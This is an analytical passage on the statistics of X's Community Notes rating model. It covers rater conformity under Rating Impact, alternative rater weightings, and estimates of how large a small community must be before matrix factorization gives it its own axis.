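Contributors can learn which ratings keep them in good standing, so our assumption that they rate honestly before X decides whose ratings to count may not hold. In September 2022, X introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a contributor's ratings match the eventual verdict and falls when they do not. New contributors must reach a minimum score before they can write notes.

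*Auditing the Auditors* examines how raters behaved before and after this change, from June 2022 to May 2023. The researchers refitted X's model week by week and used 1 October 2022 as the cutoff. Their "minority" is the smaller side of the main axis, which had 41.6% of raters before the change, so it is not a small group in the sense used here.

After the change, the smaller side's share fell to 36.2%, and its members' average distance from zero fell from 0.522 to 0.413. That drop in distance is smaller than the reported margins of about 0.18 and 0.22. For 1,202 people active both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and the model's viewpoint term fell from 0.792 to 0.525. In the twelve weeks after the change, raters on the smaller side also gave 7.5 percentage points less of their attention to controversial notes, relative to other raters.

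These patterns are consistent with people on the losing side starting to rate strategically, but they have other possible causes. Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, and the program was expanding at the time. If X averages its penalties, an influx of raters with few ratings would also bring the average position closer to zero, even if no one changed how they rate. The researchers partly address this by comparing existing users with people who joined after 1 October. Over the following months, existing users moved further toward the majority by 0.053, a small but statistically significant difference. The researchers say the comparison does not identify the mechanism behind the shift away from controversial topics.

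They also offer a simple model of the incentive. A contributor reports

report = ρ × private judgment + (1 − ρ) × expected verdict

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and falls as notes become more controversial. If a member privately gives a note 0, expects a verdict of 1 and has a ρ of 0.6, she reports 0.4. Fitted to such reports, the rating model moves everyone's estimated position toward the majority and places people who are only slightly on the minority side on the wrong side of zero. Its estimate of helpfulness is also wrong for at least some notes, and collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't remove the error.

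The incentive to conform may be stronger for a small group than for the minority in the study. People on the smaller political side can expect some verdicts to match their ratings, but members of a group that supplies 4% of the ratings can expect the verdict to go against them whenever both camps disagree with them. Dissenting on those notes therefore lowers their standing every time. No one has tested whether members of such groups conform more.

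### Would a better weight keep the dissenter?

*Auditing the Auditors* proposes replacing the agreement score with error-based weights. The procedure first fits the ordinary one-axis model and calculates each rater's average squared error. It then refits the model with each rater's squared errors divided by that average, so predictable raters count for more. On data from July 2023 to June 2024, this reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%.

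The proposal is an improvement for raters who dissent along the main axis. Someone who reliably sides with the smaller camp has small residuals and gets a high weight, even if their side usually loses. The proposal fails for a group whose view lies off the axis, because the weight depends only on the size of the residuals. In the earlier four-note example, the minority member and the coin-tosser would get the same weight, and the partisan, who has no residual, would get an unlimited one.

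Goyal and colleagues considered and rejected this kind of weighting. In their data, the weight rose sharply with a rater's distance from zero. They also note that the weighting favors people who rate everything "helpful" and penalizes those whose views do not fit on a single axis.

Their alternative keeps one axis and gives each rater a quality sensitivity, ρ_i, which multiplies the note's intercept:

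predicted rating = μ + i_u + ρ_i × i_n + f_u · f_n

(This ρ_i is unrelated to the ρ in the model of conformity.) A rater's value is around 1 if their judgments, after leniency and ideology are removed, rise and fall with note quality, and near 0 if what remains is unrelated to quality. The model does not allow negative values. In the fitted model, the median rater had 1.01 and the lowest 1% had 0.48 or less. On notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, the method needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the standard model to reach the same accuracy, although the researchers measured accuracy against each model's own later estimates. In the simulated attacks, the method reduced the movement of targeted notes by 8–39%.

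The next table compares the three approaches for a hypothetical member of a small group. She rates ordinary notes much as other people do but opposes the consensus on notes about her group. We assume that she matches the verdict on 85% of ordinary notes, that the model's predictions of her ratings are off by 0.2 on ordinary notes and by 0.8 on notes about her group, and that both kinds of notes vary equally in quality. The weights are relative to those of a similar rater who never dissents, and we ignore the penalties.

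| Share of her ratings that dissent | X's agreement filter | Weight by size of residuals | Quality sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | kept (0.85) | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10% | kept (0.77) | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| 25% | removed (0.64) | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 50% | removed (0.43) | 0.12 | 0 |

Of the three methods, weighting by residuals most reduces the influence of a member who dissents only occasionally. Quality sensitivity reduces it much less, but still counts her dissent as a failure to recognize good notes. Each person has one weight for all subjects, so a member who knows more than anyone else about a ritual has the same reduced influence on notes about it as on notes about the weather.

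Quality sensitivity does have an advantage for people with few ratings, because its penalty pulls their weight toward 1. A new member starts with nearly full influence and loses it only as evidence builds up, whereas X's filter excludes her until she has a record. However, the weight is less reliable for occasional raters. When Goyal and colleagues split each person's ratings into two halves and estimated sensitivity from each half, the two estimates correlated at 0.89 among people with at least 500 ratings but only 0.33 among those with 20 to 50.

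They also tested whether the method could pick out bad raters planted in the real data. It ranked an honest rater above a bad one about 96% of the time. But the bad raters voted by ideology, at random or always "helpful", and none represented a community with a consistent view off the main axis. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the method would mistake such a community for bad raters.

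## How large a group must be to get an axis of its own

An additional axis could record what members of a small group have in common, which a single weight for each rater cannot do, but X's deployed scorers fit only one axis. If X allowed more, a group's pattern would get an axis only if it were stronger than the other patterns that could fill it, strong enough to outweigh the penalty, and distinguishable from random variation in the ratings.

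No one appears to have published the minimum size a group needs to get its own axis in Community Notes. The figures below are order-of-magnitude estimates that apply general theorems about large tables to the size of X's data.

### The strength of a pattern

Suppose three members of a religious minority each rate the same four notes, and each member's residuals in the one-axis fit are +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5. Two lists are enough to reproduce all twelve residuals, one with an entry for each rater (1, 1, 1) and one with an entry for each note (+1, −1, +1, −1). Each residual is the rater's entry times the note's entry times 0.5.

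A table that two lists can reproduce in this way contains a single pattern. The pattern's strength, or singular value, is the square root of the sum of the squared cells. Here it is √(12 × 0.25), or about 1.7.

Real tables contain many patterns. We can write any table as a sum of orthogonal patterns, each with its own singular value. The squares of these singular values add up to the sum of all the squared cells, so a pattern with a large singular value accounts for much of the table.

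If *k* raters differ from everyone else by δ on *m_g* notes, the block contains k × m_g cells of size δ, and its strength is

δ√(k × m_g)

A group can get its own axis only if its members rate some notes higher than other people do and some lower. If they rated every note half a point lower, the model would lower their rater intercepts, and they would look like harsh raters rather than a distinct group.

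In Community Notes, nearly all of the cells are blank. If we write a blank as zero and a random share *p* of the cells have ratings, each cell is on average p times its full value, and the strength of the pattern falls to

pδ√(k × m_g)

As ratings become sparser, the total size of the members' residuals shrinks more slowly than the strength of their shared pattern. The sum of the squared residuals is proportional to p, the fraction of cells with ratings, so its square root is proportional to √p. When only 1% of the cells have ratings, the total size of the residuals falls to a tenth of its full value, but the strength of the shared pattern falls to a hundredth. The rest of the residuals look like scatter because most members have rated different notes.

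### Competition for the available axes

A model with two axes uses them for the two patterns that reduce the squared error the most. To compare a group's pattern with others, we can calculate its contribution to the average squared residual, which is the group's share of raters, times the share of notes on which it differs, times δ².

In Andreou and Sirivianos's refit on X's data from June 2026, the political axis lowered the average squared error on unseen ratings by about 0.055, and the second axis lowered it by about 0.009 more. A group that differs by δ = 0.5 on every note, the distance between "helpful" and "somewhat helpful", would match the second axis if it had about 3.5% of all raters, or 37,000 people. It would need about 22%, or 235,000 people, to displace politics from a one-axis model.

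Most groups disagree with everyone else about only some things. If a group differs on only 1% of notes and rates those notes no more often than other people do, its pattern could not match the second axis even if the group included every rater on X.

A religious minority would face weaker competition for a third or fourth axis, but it would compete with every other modest division among raters, including regional rivalries and the soccer fans in the Oversight Board's example.

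### What the penalty removes

Hastie, Mazumder and colleagues (2014), in *Matrix Completion and Low-Rank SVD via Fast Alternating Least Squares*, proved that in a full table, a penalty of size λ on squared factors lowers the strength of every pattern (its singular value) by λ, and sets any that would become negative to zero. Statisticians call this soft-thresholding. With λ = 3, patterns of strength 10, 5 and 2 become 7, 2 and 0. The result also holds when the number of axes is limited.

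If a pattern has strength *s* and the model gives it strength *z*, half the squared error is ½(*s* − *z*)². The penalty for representing the pattern is smallest when *z* is divided evenly between the rater factors and the note factors, which makes the penalty λ*z*. The sum of this penalty and the error term is smallest at *z* = *s* − λ, or at zero if *s* is less than λ.

The finished fit to a sparse table has no such simple formula, but the same cut-off determines whether a new axis starts to form. While the axis's factors are all near zero, enlarging them slightly reduces the error in proportion to the strength of the pattern they follow and raises the penalty in proportion to λ. The axis therefore grows only if the largest singular value of the residual table, with blanks set to zero, is greater than λ. Hastie and colleagues' conditions for incomplete tables lead to the same rule.

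If X's program sums its errors and penalties, λ is 0.03, which is too low to prevent almost any axis from forming. Even one person's 199 ratings, with a typical error of 0.29, have a strength of 0.29 × √199, or about 4.1, far above 0.03. If the program averages its errors and penalties, as its code suggests, the equivalent λ for the June 2026 data is about 4.0, the geometric mean of a penalty of about 6 on each rater and 2.7 on each note. In a table without noise, a group that differs by 0.5 on every note would then need about 3,800 members before its axis began to form.

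Noise makes it easier for an axis to form, but the axis may not describe the group. *Empirical Bayes Linked Matrix Decomposition* (2024) recommends a conservative penalty of σ(√n + √m) for a full table with *n* rows, *m* columns and random errors of size σ, because it tends to remove patterns that are only noise. Multiplying by √p to allow for the blanks gives about 6.9 for X's data. X's penalty is smaller than this under either convention, so random variation could produce an extra axis even with no group.

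The penalty also subtracts the same amount from every pattern, whatever its strength. On this scale the political axis has a strength of about 32, so a penalty of 4 removes about an eighth of it. A pattern just strong enough to stand out from the noise, at about 6.9, loses more than half. *Empirical Bayes Linked Matrix Decomposition* describes this as a general limitation of the method and notes that larger singular values should be penalized less because they contain relatively more signal. Nadakuditi (2013) makes a similar criticism in *OptShrink* and derives a correction that shrinks strong patterns proportionally less. This correction would make the main axes more accurate, but it would not recover a pattern hidden by noise.

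### Standing out from the noise

Even a table of random numbers has a strongest pattern, because some raters and notes will line up by chance. Statisticians study how strong a real pattern must be to stand out using the spiked matrix model, in which they plant a simple pattern in a random table. *Data Field Theory* (2026) reviews the central result, due to Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, that the planted pattern becomes visible abruptly at a critical strength.

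Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out this transition for rectangular n × m tables. If every cell has independent random errors of size σ, the critical strength is σ(nm)^¼. The strongest fitted pattern points partly toward a planted pattern above this strength, but its correlation with a weaker one falls to zero as the table becomes very large. A group slightly below the threshold therefore gets no usable axis, rather than a blurred one.

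Missing ratings weaken the pattern in proportion to p and the noise in proportion to √p, as Nadakuditi proved under conditions discussed below. The group's pattern is therefore visible if

pδ√(k × m_g) > σ√p × (nm)^¼

Squaring both sides and solving for k gives the number of members the group needs:

k > σ²√(nm) / (p × δ² × m_g)

Nadakuditi tested the theory on simulated 400-by-400 tables containing a pattern at twice the critical strength. The formula predicted that the pattern would disappear once fewer than 25% of the cells were observed, and the simulation results closely matched this.

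For X, n is 1.07 million raters, m is 2.33 million notes and p is 0.0085%. We set σ to 0.29, roughly the error left in Andreou and Sirivianos's two-axis fit, and keep δ at 0.5. The last column of the table repeats the comparison with their second axis.

| Notes on which the group differs | How much members rate | Members needed to stand out from noise | Members needed to match the second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
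| Every note | average (199 ratings each) | 2,700 | 37,000 |
| Every note | 85 ratings each | 15,000 | 200,000 |
| 10% of notes | average | 27,000 | 370,000 |
| 1% of notes | average | 266,000 | more than all raters |
| 1% of notes | ten times as densely on those notes | 2,700 | 37,000 |

To get its own axis, a group that differs on 1% of notes needs about 266,000 members, a quarter of all raters, if its members spread their ratings evenly across all notes. Each member would then have rated only about two of the 23,000 notes on which the group differs. If each had rated about 20 of those notes instead, the group would need about 2,700 members, a hundredth as many.

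Density matters this much because the model has to compare members with one another. Two members who have each rated two of the 23,000 notes at random have an average of 0.0002 notes in common. With 20 ratings each, the average is 0.017, a hundred times as high. The group would also need far fewer members, so its total number of ratings on these notes would fall from about 530,000 to 53,000. A small group therefore gains more from concentrating its ratings than from recruiting people who rarely rate notes about it.

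A group just above the minimum size gets an inaccurate axis. According to the formula of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, the squared correlation between the fitted rater positions and the true pattern is about 0.11 for a group 10% larger than the minimum, 0.56 for one twice the minimum, and 0.80 for one four times the minimum. The group that needed 2,700 members to be visible would therefore need about 11,000 for a fairly accurate axis.

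We can also express the threshold as a share of raters. For a group that differs on every note and rates as much as other people, this share is

(σ² / δ²) / √(ratings per rater × ratings per note)

In the 2026 data, a group must make up about 0.25% of raters to get its own axis. With the same σ and δ, the required share in the dataset that Wojcik and colleagues used in 2022 would have been about 1.3%, or about 40 of its 3,261 raters. The number of ratings has grown a thousandfold since then, but the required share has fallen only about fivefold because most of the growth came from additional raters and notes. If the numbers of raters and notes both doubled and people rated as much as before, the required share would stay the same, so a group would need twice as many members.

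### Why the real threshold is probably higher

The estimate of 2,700 assumes that the group is unanimous. If only half its members hold the distinctive view and the rest rate like everyone else, the group needs about 5,400 members.

It also assumes that ratings are missing at random, with every rater equally likely to rate every note. Chen and Bayati (2021), in *Learning to Recommend Using Non-Uniform Data*, call this assumption unrealistic because some users rate much more than others and some items get far more ratings. They cite Srebro and Salakhutdinov, who found that uneven sampling makes predictions significantly worse and increases the amount of data needed.

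Activity on X is uneven, and the most active 1% of raters have given about 4,600 ratings each. If one such rater's residuals were purely random, with a typical size of 0.29, their row would still have a strength of 0.29 × √4,600, or about 20, nearly three times the 6.9 expected from noise spread evenly across the table. A new axis could therefore start by following the quirks of one very active rater. A group that differs on every note would need about 91,000 members of average activity to produce a pattern as strong as that row.

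Chen and Bayati propose adjusting the penalty to account for how likely each rating was to be observed. Their method predicted ratings better than several alternatives on simulated and real data, and was also more accurate for less active users. Such an adjustment might help small groups, although no one seems to have tried it on Community Notes. The method still assumes that whether a rating is missing does not depend on what the rating would have been. This seems doubtful for a note that offends a religious minority, because offended members have more reason to rate it than other members do. Their ratings would make the group's data denser, which helps the model detect a pattern, but would also make the group look more united than it is.

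The theorems also require the noise to be equally large in every cell. Raters probably vary in consistency, and notes vary in clarity. *Universality and sharp matrix concentration inequalities* (2022) observes that little appears to be known about these transitions in sparse tables. The paper extends the theory to some sparse and dependent cases, but mostly those that behave like the classical model with equal noise.

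Nadakuditi's theorem also requires the pattern to be spread over most of the raters and notes, with no small set accounting for a large part of it. This condition is harder for a small group to meet. The whole pattern of a group of 2,700 is concentrated in one rater in 400. The theorem describes what happens as tables grow without limit, so it does not give an exact size at which this concentration becomes a problem. Methods designed to find concentrated patterns might detect such a group more easily than a general search for strong axes does.

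### Research on small communities in networks

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in networks, that of recovering hidden communities from who is linked to whom. In the standard model, people are more likely to be linked to members of their own community than to anyone else. According to *Gap-Free Clustering* (2023), nearly all guarantees that an algorithm will recover every community exactly require each community to have at least about √n members, apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of people in the network. For a network as large as X's pool of raters, √n is about 1,000. In an experiment in the same paper, the method's output was enough to recover the largest community and a medium-sized one, though the medium-sized one showed up less cleanly. The method missed the smaller communities.

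The formula derived above gives the same square root in a comparable case. If every rater has rated every note, there are as many notes as raters, and the group differs from the other raters on as many notes as it has members, the condition becomes k > (σ/δ)√n. This agreement supports the general form of the estimate but not the figures for X, because each rater there has rated only a small fraction of the notes.

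*Recovering Unbalanced Communities in the Stochastic Block Model* (2022) explains that small communities are hard to recover partly because an algorithm may confuse them with random links. *Breaking the Small Cluster Barrier of Graph Clustering* (2013) proposes a partial solution. An algorithm can still recover large communities when small ones are present, so we can find the large ones first, remove their members and search the remaining network. The minimum size a community needs to be recovered falls at each step because fewer members remain.

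This "peeling" strategy does not transfer directly to raters. Members of a religious minority may also belong to the left or the right, so removing the political camps would remove most of the minority too. We could remove notes instead. If we kept only the 1% of notes on which the group differs, the number of members needed at average density would fall from 266,000 to about 27,000. But someone would have to identify those notes, perhaps by topic, and few people would have rated enough of them. At average density, each rater would have about two ratings left, well below X's minimum of ten.

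A much simpler rule can recover some communities below the square-root barrier. In *Recovering Small Communities in the Planted Partition Model*, Gösgens and Dreveton (2025) analyze a rule that puts two linked people in the same community if they have more than one neighbor in common. In a network of n people, it can exactly recover communities with on the order of log n members. For a million people, log n is about 14, though the theorem allows for a constant multiple of that. The rule doesn't require knowing the number of communities or their sizes in advance.

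Gösgens and Dreveton's result depends on communities having few links between them, which is unlikely for raters on X. We could link two raters whenever they have rated the same note and their residuals have the same sign. If ratings were spread evenly, a member of a group of 2,700 would share a rated note with about 45 other members and 18,000 outsiders. About half the outsiders would agree by chance, giving roughly 9,000 misleading links for 45 real ones. Requiring agreement on several notes would remove many of the misleading links, but also nearly all the real ones, since two members rarely share even one rated note.

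The rule might work better for a community that rates a separate set of notes, because outsiders would have few chances to agree with its members. Some small-language communities may fit this description better than religious minorities whose members rate notes in a majority language.

Another method might therefore find groups too small for matrix factorization to detect. Nadakuditi calls it a largely open question whether any method that does not rely on singular values can reliably recover a general pattern below the threshold. The network results suggest that the answer depends on both the group's size and how the ratings are arranged.

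### When membership is known

These numbers are large because the model has to infer who belongs to the group. If X already had a list of the group's members, a few of their ratings would be enough to test whether the group rejects a particular note.

Suppose 90% of other raters found a note helpful and 10% did not. If group members judged the note as everyone else does, the probability that four of them would all choose "not helpful" is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Four "not helpful" ratings from known members would therefore be strong evidence that the group sees this note differently. In the earlier case where members rate 1% of notes very densely, a model without labels needed 2,700 members and about 53,000 ratings to find the same disagreement.

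Testing every note would require a stricter standard. With 2.33 million notes and four members rating each, all four would reject about 230 notes by chance alone. Requiring seven unanimous rejections would reduce the expected number of false alarms to less than one. This calculation doesn't depend on the group's size, so a community of 200 could pass the test if seven of its members rated a note and all rejected it.

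Imperfect labels can still be useful. If only half the people with a label share the group's view, we might see five or six rejections among ten ratings. Five or more rejections would occur by chance in only about one in 600 notes, so the evidence would still be fairly strong for a single note.

The small numbers also make such a test easier to abuse. The calculation assumes that members rate independently, but seven people who coordinate, or who falsely claim to belong to the group, could produce the same result. X would need a reliable way to identify the group's members, but its modelling groups cover only region, country and language.

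## How extra axes are tested for, and what the tests found on X

Random variation can produce an extra axis in a fitted model, so finding one does not show that raters really disagree along it. The usual test is to hide some ratings, fit the model to the rest, and see whether the extra axis improves predictions of the hidden ones.

### Predicting hidden ratings

An extra axis gives the model another number for each rater and each note, so it can nearly always match the ratings it was fitted to more closely, whether or not those numbers describe a real disagreement. Marble and Tyler (2021), in *The Structure of Political Choices*, measured this problem by fitting models with up to 25 dimensions to US Senate votes from 2005–2007 and to a 2012 election survey of 2,054 people. Accuracy on hidden Senate votes began to fall after three dimensions, and accuracy on hidden survey answers began to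 fall after one. Anyone who checked only the fitted data would have overestimated the number of dimensions.

Marble and Tyler hid individual cells of the table instead of whole rows or columns, because the model can't estimate a person's position if all of that person's votes are hidden. Andreou and Sirivianos did the same with X's data, hiding a random 2% of ratings so that every rater and note still appeared in the fit.

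Without this check, a close fit is weak evidence of how many axes there are. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, the study of withdrawn notes discussed earlier, fitted a model with 200 dimensions and no penalty to 34.6 million ratings from 406,181 raters on 372,980 notes. The model had about 156 million adjustable factors, or 4.5 for every rating. It reproduced the ratings it was fitted to with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.96. With more factors than ratings, it could have fitted them this closely even if most of its dimensions captured only noise.

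The researchers used their 200-dimension model to compare raters with note writers, based on how both had rated other notes, and sorted the raters into similar, opposed and "general" ones. They then reran X's algorithm with only the general raters. They did not claim to have found 200 kinds of disagreement. One of the dimensions might describe a small religious community, but the study has no test that could distinguish it from a chance pattern in the data.

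### Why a large share of variance proves little

An axis can also be judged by its share of the variance, meaning how much of the spread in the notes' fitted positions lies along it. In Andreou and Sirivianos's two-axis fit to the June 2026 data, the political axis has 57.4% of the variance and the second axis has 42.6%. A control experiment shows that this large share is not strong evidence for the second axis.

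In the control, Andreou and Sirivianos kept the list of notes each rater had rated but randomly shuffled the ratings across the whole table. This removed any connection between a rater's viewpoint and their ratings. When they fitted two axes to the shuffled table, each axis accounted for half the variance, but the two together predicted hidden ratings slightly worse, by 0.0002, than a model with no axes.

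A model allowed to fit two axes will use both. If the table contains no real pattern, the model fits two chance patterns of about equal strength. A weak axis in real data can also look about as strong as the others. When Andreou and Sirivianos allowed three axes, the third added very little to the predictions, even though the three shares were nearly equal, at 36.1%, 33.0% and 30.9%.

### Two axes on X, and perhaps a third

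The next table gives the model's error on hidden ratings. The error is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings.

| Number of axes | Error, July 2026 data | Improvement from the last axis | Error, June 2026 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (intercepts only) | 0.3771 | | 0.3759 |
| 1 | 0.3085 | 0.0687 | 0.2936 |
| 2 | 0.2899 | 0.0185 | 0.2784 |
| 3 | 0.2892 | 0.0008 | not completed |

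(The improvements were calculated from unrounded errors.) Andreou and Sirivianos ran the full comparison on the July release because X keeps only its latest release online, and the June file was no longer available when they fit the third axis. The July release had fewer usable ratings than June's, at 55.7 million.

The evidence for a second axis is strong. Adding one reduces the error by about a quarter as much as the political axis does in the July data, and by a little under a fifth as much in the June data. When Andreou and Sirivianos repeated the test with five different random sets of hidden ratings, the improvement averaged 0.022 and ranged from 0.015 to 0.030. The two-axis model was still improving when it reached its training limit, so the table may understate the benefit of the second axis.

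It may also overstate the benefit of the third axis, since a fully trained two-axis model would have left less to improve. In any case, the improvement of 0.0008 is small compared with the effect of training choices. On the June data, the one-axis model had an error of 0.3022 after a fixed 300 rounds of training and 0.2936 when training stopped at the best point, a difference more than ten times the improvement from the third axis. Andreou and Sirivianos call the third axis marginal and leave open whether it is real.

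### Learning a rater's position from other topics

The second axis improves predictions, but it might only record what a note is about or how controversial it is, rather than a viewpoint. Andreou and Sirivianos tested this with the two topics farthest out on that axis: COVID and vaccines, and Ukraine and Russia.

They first removed all notes on both topics and estimated each rater's two positions from 45.9 million ratings on eight other topics, including immigration, guns and cryptocurrency. They then kept those positions fixed, used half of the ratings on each removed topic to place its notes, and tried to predict the other half. If a rater's second position reflected only the subjects of the notes used to estimate it, it should not have helped predict these ratings.

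| Removed topic | Error with intercepts only | With the first axis | With both axes | Improvement from the second axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID and vaccines | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 | 0.064 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 | 0.070 |

The second axis helped more than the first on both topics. When Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the second-axis positions among raters, the improvement disappeared and the error rose slightly. Controversy alone does not explain the result either, because the model had to predict which raters would like a note, and it could not do that just from how divisive the note was.

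This is good evidence that raters have a second, fairly general viewpoint, but weaker evidence that this viewpoint is the second axis of the main fit. The second axis learned from the eight topics correlates only weakly with the main fit's second axis (0.26), and equally weakly with its political axis. Two axes of similar strength can be rotated without changing any prediction, so it is hard to match individual axes across fits.

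The transfer test also favors viewpoints that affect ratings on many topics. If members of a religious minority rated like everyone else except on notes about their religion, removing that topic would remove everything that distinguishes them. Their positions, estimated from the remaining notes, could not help predict the missing ratings, so their disagreement would fail the test even if it were unanimous and sincere.

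### What the second axis measures

Andreou and Sirivianos call the second axis "institutional trust" because of how topics are arranged along it. Notes on Ukraine and COVID average −0.195 and −0.194, while notes on immigration and cryptocurrency are close to zero, at −0.025 and −0.024. On the political axis, immigration divides raters more than any other topic, so the second axis does not simply measure controversy. One explanation is that disputes about vaccines and the war depend partly on whether people believe health agencies, governments and mainstream news outlets.

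Authors also tend to write notes that match their own position on the second axis, with a correlation of 0.358, as we would expect if the axis reflects something they believe. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's finding that X's single factor partly tracks hostility to elites is consistent with this. Surveys also lend the idea some plausibility. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) measures anti-elite sentiment separately from economic left–right views, and finds that the same country often has different positions on the paper's four dimensions of opinion.

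The "trust in institutions" label is based on a keyword search that assigned only 21% of notes to a topic and works best in English. Nobody asked the raters whether they trust institutions. The label also fits some topics poorly. Notes on Israel and Gaza spread about as widely along the second axis as along the first, and trust in institutions does not obviously explain why.

Andreou and Sirivianos examined two other explanations that their transfer test can't rule out. The second axis might partly reflect how lenient raters are, or it might separate people at both political extremes from those in the center. Together, these account for 9.6% of the variation in positions on the second axis among raters with at least 50 ratings, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

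Geography and language may also explain some of the variation on the second axis. X's modelling groups account for 7.1% of it, compared with 3.9% on the political axis, so some of what looks like distrust of institutions could be a difference between national or linguistic communities. If so, a single second axis may combine several communities' disagreements into one number, as the first axis does with a small group's view.

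Among people with at least 50 ratings, positions on the political axis form two clusters, but positions on the second axis are spread continuously. Finding the second axis therefore doesn't identify a distinct community of raters.

### Notes that divide raters on the second axis

Andreou and Sirivianos also took the fifth of notes that divided raters least on politics, again sorted them into five groups by distance from zero on the second axis, and checked how many in each group X had published.

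| Minimum ratings per note | Published, least divided on the second axis | Published, most divided on the second axis |
|---|---|---|
| No extra minimum | 45.8% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 63.1% | 6.1% |
| 50 | 71.9% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 71.5% | 11.7% |

The extra minimums matter because the most divided notes had 58 ratings on average, compared with 118 for the least divided, and notes with few ratings are rarely published. Requiring 100 ratings narrows the gap from seventeenfold to about sixfold. The correction is imperfect because publication itself attracts ratings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* found that ratings arrived 39% faster as soon as a note was displayed, so a minimum number of ratings favors notes that X has already published.

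The evidence does not support the conclusion that X rejects the most divided notes because its model lacks a second axis. These notes have low intercepts in both the one-axis and two-axis fits, so the current rule would not publish them either way. The limit on a note's factor is also an unlikely cause. Among notes with at least 50 ratings, the most divided ones have factors that average only 0.24 from zero in the one-axis fit, compared with 0.41 for all notes.

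The two-axis fit would, however, show who supports these notes. X could then make its rule stricter by requiring agreement across both axes, or more permissive by accepting agreement across either one. The stricter rule would help a small group stop a note that both political camps accept, but only if one of the axes represented the group.

### When polarization hides other disagreements

The second axis on X is strong enough to show up despite political polarization, but weaker ones may not be. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014) studied this problem in *Polarization and Ideology* by simulating a legislature with a known number of policy dimensions. Its 101 members cast 525 votes on up to 20 independent dimensions. The researchers then fitted a standard model of legislative voting to those votes.

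In simulated votes without parties, one or two fitted dimensions explained the votes as well as they do in the real US Senate only when the true number of dimensions was three or fewer. The researchers then split the simulated members into two parties that disagreed on one to four dimensions. Once the gap between the parties was about three times the typical spread within each, one or two dimensions seemed to be enough whether the true number was one, seven or fifteen. The Senate of 1959–1961, perhaps the least polarized since the Second World War, had a similar gap.

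Part of the reason is geometric. Suppose the parties' centers are 3 units apart on each of four dimensions, and members of each party vary around their center with a standard deviation of 1 on every dimension. The centers are then √(4 × 3²) = 6 units apart along a diagonal line. With parties of equal size, each center is 3 units from the overall mean, so the variance along that line is 3² + 1 = 10, compared with 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. A model that fits the direction with the most variance will fit the diagonal, and the other directions add little to the fit.

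The masking largely disappeared when Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks fitted a separate model to each party. They then did this with Senate votes from 1945 to 2010, a period over which the whole chamber appears increasingly one-dimensional, and found no such trend within either party. A similar test on X would fit the model separately within each political camp. Andreou and Sirivianos do not report doing this.

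Separate fits would help some small groups and hurt others. By the formula in the previous section, halving the number of raters lowers the minimum size a group needs to get its own axis by about 29%, if people rate as much as before. A religious minority entirely within one camp would benefit from this, but one split evenly between the camps would have half its members in each fit, so it would need to be about 41% larger in total than in a joint fit.

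Marble and Tyler reached a different conclusion about American politics. They tested how well models predicted votes and survey answers withheld from them, and found no evidence that several dimensions describe politicians or the public better than one. They point out that similar models of Netflix film ratings do not begin to overfit until they have 30 or 60 dimensions, so the method can detect many dimensions when they exist. But the survey had only 28 questions, and their measure averages accuracy over all respondents, so a disagreement that matters to few people, or on few questions, barely changes it.

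### Why average error can hide a small group

Andreou and Sirivianos's measure is also an average. Suppose a third axis describes a group that supplies 0.3% of all ratings and lowers the error on those ratings from 0.45 to 0.30, with no effect on anyone else. The group's average squared error falls from 0.2025 to 0.09. Across all ratings, the average squared error falls by

0.003 × (0.2025 − 0.09) ≈ 0.00034

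The two-axis model's overall error would fall from 0.2899 to about 0.2893. That 0.0006 improvement is smaller than the 0.0008 that Andreou and Sirivianos consider marginal, even though the model would predict the group's ratings much better.

The example is not evidence that the third axis on X represents such a group, because an average improvement of 0.0008 could come from a large gain for 0.4% of ratings or a tiny gain for all of them. The example also overstates how well the model would do, since a group this small is close to the noise threshold estimated in the previous section and an axis learned from ratings alone would probably describe it badly.

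Choosing the number of axes by average error can even rule out an axis that improves predictions for a small group. An extra axis adds a number for every rater, which may make predictions slightly worse for people the axis doesn't describe. If the error on the other 99.7% of ratings rose from 0.2899 to 0.2905, it would cancel the group's entire gain, and the model without the axis would score better.

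Reporting the error separately for each group would solve this. Holding out 2% of the July ratings gives about 1.1 million for testing, and a group with a 0.3% share would supply about 3,300 of them. That is plenty to distinguish an error of 0.45 from one of 0.30, unless nearly all of the group's ratings come from a handful of people. But it is difficult to know which ratings belong to the group.

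Marble and Tyler could report results by group because their survey recorded respondents' race, education, income and politics. Adding one dimension to the model raised accuracy on hidden answers from 62% to 69% for the whole sample, and from 60% to 73% for people who described themselves as clearly liberal or conservative. They also compared fitting one model to everyone with fitting a separate model to each group. How well the shared model predicts a group's answers is the relevant measure for a system that uses one model to decide which notes to publish.

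X's public data has no such labels, so an outside researcher would need a proxy. Contributors could volunteer the information in a survey and agree to have it linked to their ratings, but those who agreed might not be typical. X's modelling groups could also serve as a proxy, but only for communities that coincide with a region, country or language.

The subject of a note is easier to observe, and a breakdown by topic can reveal a larger effect than the overall figure. In the transfer test, the second axis improved predictions by 0.064 and 0.070 on the two removed topics, compared with 0.0185 across all ratings. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the tests used different procedures and Andreou and Sirivianos chose the topics for being extreme on the second axis. For a religious minority, a researcher could select notes that mention its festivals, rituals or places of worship.

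Most of the people who rate those notes may still be outsiders. If members supply 4% of the ratings on them and the model's error on members' ratings again falls from 0.45 to 0.30, the error for the whole topic falls by about 0.008. This is thirteen times the change in the overall average but far smaller than the 0.15 improvement for members. A topic breakdown can therefore show that something has changed on notes about the group, but information about the raters is needed to show whether the model now predicts the members better.

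Even a breakdown by rater covers only ratings that pass the filters, so Andreou and Sirivianos's test would exclude members with fewer than ten ratings.

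## What is known about small communities on Community Notes

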